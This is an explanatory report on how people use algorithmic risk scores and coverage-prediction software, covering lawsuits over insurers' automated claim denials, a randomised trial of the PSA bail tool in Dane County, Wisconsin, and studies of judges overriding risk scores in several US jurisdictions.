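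Cigna members sued the insurer in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them by letting an algorithm decide whether care was medically necessary, but dismissed a claim for wrongful denial of benefits, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025). He also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not handled their cases, Courthouse News reported. As in Lokken, the ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Under the US District Court's *Minute Order* (2026), Cigna has until 23 December 2026 to oppose turning the case into a class action.

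### What lawmakers and Medicare have done

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a staff report on Medicare Advantage in October 2024. According to a summary by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, the report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Unlike the plaintiffs' claims, this is a finding by investigators, but it doesn't show that the software caused the increase, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. The report recommended that Medicare make sure predictive technology does not unduly influence human reviewers.

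Federal rules already require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another suitable professional must also review any denial based on medical necessity. In February 2024, Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

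California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make these decisions, and the software can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. These laws probably give little protection to people in Medicare Advantage. Judge Tunheim dismissed the Lokken plaintiffs' claims under the insurance laws of three states, including California, because federal rules already govern how these insurers make coverage decisions.

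Medicare has begun to test AI-assisted prior authorisation in its traditional programme. Its WISeR pilot started in January 2026 in six states and covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Private technology companies review the requests, and only a clinician may refuse one. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves.

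### Does it help to require a doctor's decision?

Cigna's doctors signed the PxDx denials, and UnitedHealth says that physicians make all of its denials. A law requiring only that a doctor decide would not have stopped Cigna's practice, and would not change UnitedHealth's if its account is true. According to Becker's, many states already required medical directors to review patients' files when the PxDx story appeared. European law on automated decisions also has to distinguish real human involvement from a signature.

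A duty to consider the patient's own records requires more, because a doctor has to open the file to do it. But doctors also need time to read it. Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation and four and a half for a decision about leaving hospital, according to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the cases in four minutes, "not if you want to do a good job".

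If doctors had spent even four minutes on each claim in PxDx, reviewing 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100. An insurer facing that expense might pay many of the cheaper claims without a dispute. A strict review requirement could therefore reduce wrong denials even if doctors were poor at spotting them, because denying a claim would no longer be almost free. It would also lead insurers to pay for some unnecessary care.

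Targets and pay are harder to fix by law because they can influence even a doctor who reads every page. An insurer pays for a wrong approval immediately, but it pays for a wrong denial only if the patient appeals and wins. In 2023, 88% of denials were not appealed, so the medical director doesn't learn about most mistakes and the company has little financial reason to look for them. The WISeR pilot requires a clinician's decision but pays the clinician's employer more when Medicare spends less.

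Requiring a doctor to decide is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless someone also checks the denials that patients don't appeal. Regulators could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample each year and compare the results with the insurer's time limits, targets and bonuses. In the Lokken case, the pay and performance records could show whether naviHealth's staff were free to disagree with the forecast.

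## Bail in Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial of a risk score

In Dane County, the official who decides bail is free to disagree with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and often does. The county let Harvard's Access to Justice Lab run a randomised trial in which half of the bail hearings were held without the PSA.

A hearing takes three to seven minutes, according to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. A court commissioner, called a judge in most of the research, reads the charges and a police officer's sworn account, hears from a prosecutor and a public defender, and chooses between a signature bond and cash bail.

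Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so an arrestee who can't raise the cash usually stays in jail. State law makes holding someone without bail so burdensome that the researchers found no record of anyone trying it. High cash bail is therefore the judge's only practical way to keep an arrestee in jail. The bail decision still doesn't fully determine who stays there, because some arrestees pay cash bail, and some with signature bonds are held for another reason, such as an immigration hold.

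### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA adds up points for nine facts about the arrestee, which do not include race or gender. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the points for each of the three risks.

| Fact | Missed court date | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
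| Another charge was pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour or felony conviction (two facts) | 1 | 1 (2 if both) | 1 |
| Past violent convictions | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Past sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if more than once) | 1 (2 if more than once) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |

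A fixed scale converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. Four or more points in the last column produce a warning flag for violence. These rules are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation. During the trial, Dane County's formula recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or 6, if the flag was on, or if the case involved extradition or certain serious violent charges. Otherwise it recommended a signature bond.

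A 22-year-old arrested for theft might, for example, have another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. The points for missing court are 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which gives a score of 4. The points for a new crime are 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7, which gives a score of 5, so the formula recommends cash bail. If the defendant were 23, the new-crime total would drop to 5 and the score to 4, and the formula would recommend a signature bond.

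### How the trial worked

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the last digit of the case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so nobody could choose which group a case went into. In even-numbered cases, the judge and both lawyers received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked the printout, but the judge could still look up the arrestee's record in the state's court database.

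*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) and a 2025 PNAS study by Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse the first year of cases, with 12 months of follow-up. Both include only each person's first case, which leaves 1,891 cases, 948 with the PSA and 943 without. About 29% of the arrestees missed a court date, 28% had a new crime on record and 6% had a new violent crime. A "new crime" means an arrest or citation on a charge that could carry jail time, whether or not a conviction followed.

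Greiner and colleagues say that Commissioner Jason Hanson held the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, so the papers are almost right to describe a single judge. A photograph in the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* shows another commissioner, Brian Asmus, deciding bail in Dane County on 25 May 2018, during the first year of the trial.

### Selective labels, with ten defendants

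One of the men before Asmus that day faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once. The PSA scored his risk of missing court at 4 and recommended a signature bond. Asmus thought it was a "close call" but agreed. Two months later the man came to court with no new crimes on his record, and PBS Wisconsin concluded that the PSA appeared to have helped the commissioner make the right decision.

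The release turned out well, but the PSA helped only if Asmus would otherwise have set cash bail. If he had, the man's return to court would have looked like proof that bail worked.

This is the problem of selective labels. The table shows ten invented defendants, including what each would do on a signature bond.

| Defendant | Judge's decision | New crime on a signature bond? | Do the records show this? | The judge was |
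|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Signature bond | No | Yes | Right |
| B | Signature bond | No | Yes | Right |
| C | Signature bond | No | Yes | Right |
| D | Signature bond | No | Yes | Right |
| E | Signature bond | No | Yes | Right |
| F | Signature bond | Yes | Yes | Too lenient |
| G | Signature bond | Yes | Yes | Too lenient |
| H | Cash bail | No | No | Too harsh |
| I | Cash bail | No | No | Too harsh |
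| J | Cash bail | Yes | No | Right |

The judge made four mistakes, but a researcher with only the court's records would see two. The researcher could say the true number is between two and five, depending on how many of H, I and J needed cash bail. The records show how those three defendants behaved after the judge set cash bail, but those defendants might have behaved differently on a signature bond.

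### Comparing the judge with and without the PSA

Ben-Michael and colleagues call it a false negative when someone given a signature bond commits a new crime, and a false positive when someone given cash bail would have committed no new crime on a signature bond.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
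| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The second row gives the false negatives directly. They were 1.1 percentage points lower with the PSA.

The false positives are hidden somewhere in the third row. But chance decided which cases had a printout, so the share of arrestees who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. Call this unknown share *q*. Each of these arrestees either got a signature bond, and is in the first row, or got cash bail unnecessarily. The false positives are therefore *q* − 52.4% for the judge alone and *q* − 53.1% for the judge with the PSA. Subtract one from the other and *q* disappears:

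(*q* − 53.1%) − (*q* − 52.4%) = −0.7 percentage points

After rounding, the judge's total error rate was 1.7 points lower with the PSA than without it, although the rates themselves are unknown. Without the PSA, the judge could have been wrong in anywhere from about 22% of cases, if every cash bail was necessary, to 48%, if none was.

That difference could easily be due to chance. On these raw counts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.0 points fewer errors with the PSA to 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the arrestees' characteristics and also find no significant difference. They describe their estimates as "relatively precise", which seems generous, since the interval above includes a benefit of five fewer errors per 100 cases. They also searched for cases in which showing the PSA would help, and found only those with the violence flag and fairly high scores on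 both scales. Showing it only in those cases would lower the error rate by about one point.

The method assumes that the PSA affects what arrestees do only through the judge's decision. Otherwise *q* could differ between the groups and not cancel. The researchers argue that arrestees would not know or care whether the judge had a printout. But Greiner and colleagues report that the lawyers and the judge discussed it in open court, with the arrestee present.

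A more serious problem is that the office supervising released arrestees usually followed the printout's supervision level when there was one, and otherwise used its own judgement. Two people with the same bond could therefore have had different numbers of check-ins. If check-ins affect behaviour, the PSA could look better or worse than it was, depending on which group was supervised more closely.

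### What the PSA would have done alone

No arrestee in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, so a comparison of the PSA with the judge can give only a range of estimates. The comparison depends on the cases where they disagreed, because where they agreed, both were right or both were wrong. They disagreed in 284 of the cases the judge decided without the printout. In 195, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the records show what happened next. In the other 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows what would have happened under a signature bond.

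Suppose 70 of the 195 committed a new crime. Following the PSA would have meant justified cash bail for those 70 and unnecessary cash bail for the other 125. In the 89 hidden cases, the judge set unnecessary cash bail between 0 and 89 times. The PSA alone would therefore have produced between 36 and 125 more false positives than the judge. It would have produced between 70 fewer and 19 more false negatives, so either could be better on that measure.

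The figure of 70 is invented, but the study's results follow the same pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues use both halves of the trial to narrow the ranges, and find that relying on the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear difference in false negatives. Their preprint reports that the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for missed court dates and for violent crimes. For new crimes in general, the difference was clear only among non-white arrestees.

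Whether the judge or the PSA is better also depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes, the evidence favours the judge if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new crime. Many people would say the new crime is worse, and on that view the trial doesn't show which is better. But the evidence did not favour the PSA at any ratio the researchers tried, from 1:100 to 100:1.

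The finding counts more against the county's formula than against the scores. In the cases without a printout, the formula recommended cash bail for 36% of arrestees, whereas the judge set it for 25%. A rule that recommends cash bail for many more people will usually recommend it for more people who don't need it. The county could have made the formula more lenient by raising the cut-off from 5 to 6, without changing the scores.

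The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. This result is weak evidence about current models, and Llama 3 had neither the police account nor the lawyers' arguments.

### A judge who filtered the tool, or a tool that added nothing

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial, but the PSA affected who got them. The judge's decisions matched its recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw them (standard error 2.0). Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

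The judge overrode the PSA in 24.5% of the cases where the judge had the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the judge went against the PSA in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that is how often the judge's decisions differed from it when the judge had no printout.

One reading is that human review protected dozens of people from unnecessary bail by tempering the tool's harsh recommendations. In the half of the trial where the judge received the printout, the judge still gave signature bonds in 162 of the 335 cases where it recommended cash bail. If the county had applied its formula automatically, 335 people in that half would have faced cash bail instead of 243.

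The other reading is that the tool added nothing. The judge did about as well without it, and could have produced the same pattern of overrides without any skill at spotting bad recommendations. A judge who gives three-quarters of arrestees a signature bond will reject many of a harsher formula's recommendations, whether they are good or bad. If the judge had mainly accepted good recommendations, the error rate should have fallen as decisions moved towards the PSA. It did not clearly fall, either overall or in separate analyses of the cases with each recommendation.

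The second reading fits the evidence better, though both could be partly true. The judge's leniency may have made the formula harmless, and the scores may have given him little new information. Hanson told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the score for missing court and the record behind it. He paid less attention to the recommendation, which he doubted was based on evidence. He also thought he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If so, his experience with the PSA also influenced his decisions in the "judge alone" cases, and the trial would understate the PSA's effect.

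Hanson nevertheless called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. He told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial with two years of follow-up. It found no such effect. Seeing the PSA again changed judges' decisions modestly. For example, among arrestees with a new-crime score of 5, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of arrestees in the PSA group had a new crime on record, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent crimes, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

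Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA sorted people poorly, since arrestees with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail itself makes little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

If the second explanation is right, it also weakens the PNAS paper's definition of a correct decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the arrestee would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, even if they would also commit one on cash bail. They acknowledge that this considers only one of the two possible outcomes. In the half of cases without the PSA, 53 of the 238 people given cash bail had a new crime on record. If bail changes the behaviour of one arrestee in 20, most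 cash bail counted as correct prevents no new crime, and even a perfect prediction could improve outcomes only slightly.

### How far one county's result reaches

One person made nearly all the bail decisions in the trial. Its confidence intervals account for chance differences between arrestees, but not for differences between judges. The PSA might have led a stricter judge, or one who followed it closely, to set far more cash bail. Studies of overrides in other courts can show how much judges vary.

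Dane County was also unusual in ways that made the tool less likely to matter. About 72% of arrestees there already received only a signature bond between 2012 and 2016, so a lenient tool had less to change. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer attended every hearing, which doesn't happen everywhere. The judge ordinarily gave a signature bond when the prosecutor agreed to one, so the prosecutor may have done some of the apparent filtering.

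The lack of a large effect in Dane County matches Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion, from their review, that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing so far. They also cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that measured how well the scores separate people who go on to misbehave from those who don't. The results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

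Imai and colleagues suggest that decisions to jail people before trial may be unnecessarily severe with or without the PSA, so a judge can do better than the tool and still set too much bail. They do not conclude that judges should go back to deciding unaided. In Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science*, Greiner argues that judges and lawyers should rely more on randomised trials and less on anecdote and personal experience.

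Dane County began printing the PSA for all eligible arrestees in custody on 3 January 2020, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Four years later, the trial's final report found that the PSA had made no difference to outcomes.

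## When judges overrule risk scores: evidence from four US jurisdictions

The Dane County trial could not show how much judges differ in their use of a risk score, because one commissioner held most of the hearings. Studies of larger court systems can show this, and they also help explain why scores have changed bail and sentencing much less than early research suggested they might.

### What a simulation promised

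In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated a court that jailed defendants strictly in order of predicted risk. This court could reduce the crime rate by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the real judges had, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with the crime rate unchanged. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, "crime" here mainly meant missing a court date.

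Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem of selective labels by comparing judges. Cases reached judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The behavior of defendants whom lenient judges released therefore suggested what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try several assumptions.

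The judges were poor at ranking defendants by risk. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk rather than only the next riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offenses and to treat low-risk people charged with serious offenses as dangerous.

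Courts have not seen gains of this size, partly because they give the score to a judge, who can ignore it, whereas the simulation had no judge. The simulation also fixed either the number of people jailed or the amount of crime, but a judge with a score still chooses how many people to jail. Finally, most tools in use are simple point systems like the one in Dane County, though it is unclear how much this matters because the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better is mixed.

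A later analysis of the same data also weakens the case for removing the judge altogether. Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting a model decide only the kinds of case in which judges made these mistakes would improve on the judges' decisions. Whether it would be better to let the model decide every case depends on how much weight one gives each type of error.

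### Kentucky: a recommendation without a new prediction

A tool can influence a judge by predicting what a defendant will do or by recommending a decision. Most courts introduce predictions and recommendations together, but Kentucky introduced them separately.

From March 2011 to June 2013, the state used a fixed set of 12 questions to score defendants from 0 to 24. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the points. A defendant would score 13, the top of the "moderate" range, for being arrested while another case was pending (7 points) and having a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2). One more point, such as for having no verified means of support, would make the defendant "high" risk. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of the arrest and could mention the risk level, but not the exact score. The judge decided within minutes.

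On 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk and left the scoring unchanged. Officers now had to tell judges the risk level, and judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used about 131,000 cases to measure the effect of the recommendations. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, relative to the trend among high-risk defendants, an increase of about half. But some judges may have ignored the risk level before the law made it a compulsory part of the call, so part of the increase could come from the prediction rather than the recommendation.

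To separate the two, Albright compared defendants whose scores were just above or just below a cutoff between risk levels. Their scores were almost the same, so a large gap in how judges treated them must come mostly from something that changes at the cutoff.

| Border between risk levels | What differs at the border | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | The label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
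| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | Only the label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper border, the gap grew by 6.2 points when the recommendation took effect. Some of that growth could be due to judges hearing the label for the first time, and the lower border can be used to estimate how much. The label's effect there was 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges already used the label in about 80% of cases. Albright calculates that the other 20% could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, so the recommendation itself raised the rate of avoiding money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points. This is an increase of roughly 30–40%, since only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail.

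These limits don't allow for chance, and the figures from before the law are based on less than three months of cases. But a simpler check supports the result. When people charged with a misdemeanour had no risk factors, judges learned nothing new from the label "low risk". These people's rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### A shield against blame

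Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A judge who worries about their reputation therefore has a reason to be harsh. Once the legislature has recommended release, the judge can share the blame with it, so leniency becomes less risky.

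These judges mostly had the information already, so the results rule out the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges. The results do not establish that blame was the reason, because judges may instead have wanted to do what the legislature asked or found it easier to accept a default than to justify a departure.

Interviews make the blame theory more plausible. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. Some described a rule of avoiding decisions that could put them in the next day's newspaper. One admitted citing the score when a victim wanted the defendant locked up: "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification". In the hearings Esthappan observed, judges cited the scores when this was politically useful and otherwise said they were ruling "despite the" score.

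The protection matters mostly for lenient decisions, because judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested. This may be why judges still reject so many recommendations to release people. Before the Kentucky law, about 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of defendants without requiring money bail. The law raised that share considerably, but it remained far below 90%.

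### Effects that faded, and a wider racial gap

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), a study of over a million criminal cases in Kentucky, found that bail decisions became significantly more lenient but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. One likely reason is that some defendants would have paid the bail anyway. The leniency also faded as judges returned to their old habits. The additional releases were accompanied by more missed court dates and more crime before trial.

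The recommendation also helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In Albright's (2024) earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, release without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated the two groups similarly at the same risk levels.

Individual judges did not necessarily treat the two groups differently. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the gap between the groups shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the gap arose because judges in areas with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Black defendants in those areas still benefited less from a rule that was supposed to be the same across the state. Stevenson similarly found that the law had no effect on racial disparities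 in pretrial detention once she accounted for regional trends.

### Virginia: departures at sentencing

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from jail or prison to another punishment. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac reported that risk assessment reforms in Virginia and Kentucky had little to no effect on incarceration rates. The tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but this did little to change judges' decisions. Judges also varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations.

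In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac examined who benefited when judges departed from the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that an offender's age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency. Race also predicted departures, but towards longer sentences for Black offenders, which may reflect bias among judges.

Some of these departures are easier to defend than others. A bail judge is supposed to consider only what the defendant might do before trial, but a sentencing judge also has to decide how much punishment the offender deserves. Youth tends to raise a risk score but can also make a person less blameworthy. A judge who gives a young offender a shorter sentence than the tool suggests may therefore agree entirely with its prediction, but considerations of blame do not justify a longer sentence because of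 race.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the people judges locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges were responding to real warning signs that the tool did not account for, the increase in reoffending would have been larger than estimated.

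The tool's influence in Virginia declined over time, as it did in Kentucky. Lång and colleagues feared the opposite in mammography, where good results might lead radiologists to rely too much on AI. One possible reason is that a radiologist who acts on the software's mark may soon learn from a biopsy that it was right, while a judge rarely gets such clear evidence in a score's favour. According to Esthappan, support from court administrators also weakened in Kentucky.

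### Which judges' overrides help

An override is useful only if the judge has information the tool lacks and uses it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this for bail judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The study covers 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

Judges can override a tool because they want to release more or fewer people, or because they disagree about who is risky. To measure only the second kind of disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 800 of 1,000 defendants, they compared that group with the 800 defendants the algorithm scored lowest. Any additional missed court dates and new arrests in the judge's group would then reflect whom the judge released, not how many. To estimate what jailed defendants would have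 done if released, the researchers relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges and extrapolated from the results of more lenient judges.

On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 additional cases for every 1,000 people released. The average concealed large differences between judges:

- About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.
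- About 20% did worse than the algorithm but better than they would have done by overriding at random.
- Nearly 70% did no better than random.

This result can be reconciled with the Dane County trial, in which the judge did better than the tool on some outcomes. Much of that judge's advantage came from being more lenient than the county's formula, and Angelova and colleagues removed any such advantage by holding the release rate fixed. A judge can therefore improve on a badly chosen cut-off and still be worse than the tool at telling which defendants are risky.

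The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for apparently similar defendants. The two groups were also similar in age, politics and experience, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second model that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that the additional information helped them. The others did worse than the model, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

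In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little about risk, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to jail people who looked low-risk.

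However, one-tenth of 62 judges is only about six people, so this account of what good judges do needs testing elsewhere. It is also hard to turn into policy. To let only its best judges override the tool, a court would have to analyse thousands of past decisions to identify them. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail, but nobody knows whether weaker judges would use those facts well.

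### New York City: why disagreement is not itself error

New York City's Release Assessment predicts whether a defendant will return to court. It can recommend release on recognizance, which means release without bail or supervision. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) studied 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The table's last column is calculated from the first two columns of figures.

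| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges ordered release | Judges followed a recommendation to release | Highest possible, given how many people judges released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 32% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 55% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

The 30% for violent felonies mostly reflects how much stricter judges were than the tool, rather than widespread disagreement with its judgement about individual defendants. The tool recommended release for 79 of every 100 people facing these charges, but judges released only 25. Even if the tool had recommended release for all 25, judges would have followed only 32% of its 79 release recommendations.

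It also doesn't show that judges used the tool to choose whom to release. If they had released the same number of people at random, they would have followed 25% of the recommendations in violent cases, which is not much below 30%. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges looked at the recommendations.

Whether the judges were too strict depends partly on what bail is for. New York judges may set bail only to ensure that a defendant returns to court, not because they think the person is dangerous. The tool's recommendations are well supported on that basis, since 90% of the people it recommended for release and judges did release attended every court date. That figure doesn't cover the people whom judges did not release, who may have been less reliable in ways the tool missed. State law also requires judges to consider facts that the tool leaves out, such as a history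 of using firearms, so a judge can have a legal reason to depart from a sound prediction.

Differences between judges are better evidence of error. For non-violent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of recommendations to release, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed 39–43%. The boroughs still differed after Goh and colleagues accounted for charges, criminal history and demographics. Unless defendants differed in some way the data didn't capture, judges in some boroughs must have been too strict or those in others too lenient.

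The racial gap is also hard to justify. The tool recommended release for 87% of Black and 85% of white defendants. In violent felony cases, judges followed that recommendation for 26% of Black and 43% of white defendants. Adjusting for criminal history, housing and other factors reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to nine. But the tool had already taken criminal history and housing into account, so judges who held them against defendants were probably counting the same facts twice.

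### Would following the tool more often help?

The research institute RAND compared judges who usually follow a tool's advice with judges who usually don't (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*). When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges agreed less than 40% of the time and 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. Judges who followed the tool at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it at a low rate. But recidivism was no different between the two groups, and racial disparities in detention were smaller among the judges who followed the tool more.

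The comparison counts everyone assigned to each group of judges, whether or not they were released, so selective labels are less of a problem. If the two groups of judges had similar defendants, the stricter judges jailed many people without any visible benefit to public safety. Perhaps those people posed little risk, or time in jail made some of them more likely to offend later, which would cancel out the crimes that jail prevented.

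Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom follow the tool followed it more often, courts could release more people with no effect on public safety. Their comparison does not establish this, because judges who choose to follow a tool may differ in other ways from judges who are pressured to follow it. When Kentucky pressured all its judges to follow its tool, missed court dates and crime increased.

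The results from the mid-Atlantic city suggest that requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would probably improve most judges' decisions, and the court's decisions on average, but would also prevent the best judges from correcting the algorithm's mistakes.

### Do judges rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show little sign of relying too much on scores or treating them as a shortcut, citing the frequent overrides and the tool's declining influence in Virginia. This fairly describes the average US judge in these studies, whose bigger problem seems to be overriding advice without good reason.

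A judge who rejects half of a tool's recommendations could still be accepting the other half without thinking. One judge told Esthappan that he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score but goes straight to the number when he is in a hurry. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although defendants just above and below it posed almost the same risk.

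It also matters whether the advice is to release or to detain. The recommendations that judges in Kentucky and New York resisted were mostly for release, which could embarrass the judges if something went wrong. They might accept a mistaken recommendation to detain much more readily. The Dane County commissioner rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, but that is mainly evidence about one person.

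Laboratory experiments also find that advice has limited influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen asked people to predict how defendants would behave. Those who saw an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than those who did not, but clearly less accurate than the algorithm. The advice reduced false alarms about both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

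The participants in these experiments only made predictions, and nobody would blame them for a crime if they were wrong. Kentucky's judges risked such blame, and the recommendation changed their decisions even when it contained no new information about the defendant. A judge who follows a tool to avoid blame may not particularly trust its accuracy, so warning the judge about its errors would probably make little difference.

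## VioGén in Spain: police who almost always accept the risk level

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, software called VioGén estimates her risk of further violence. Police officers leave the estimate unchanged about 95% of the time, whereas many US judges overrule risk scores freely. The risk level determines how much police protection the woman gets, so the most dangerous mistake is to accept a level that is too low.

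Spain introduced VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. In September 2026 the system had 106,549 active cases, 21 of them at extreme risk, according to Europa Press's *Interior detecta en VioGén 106.549 casos activos* (2026).

### From the police report to the risk level

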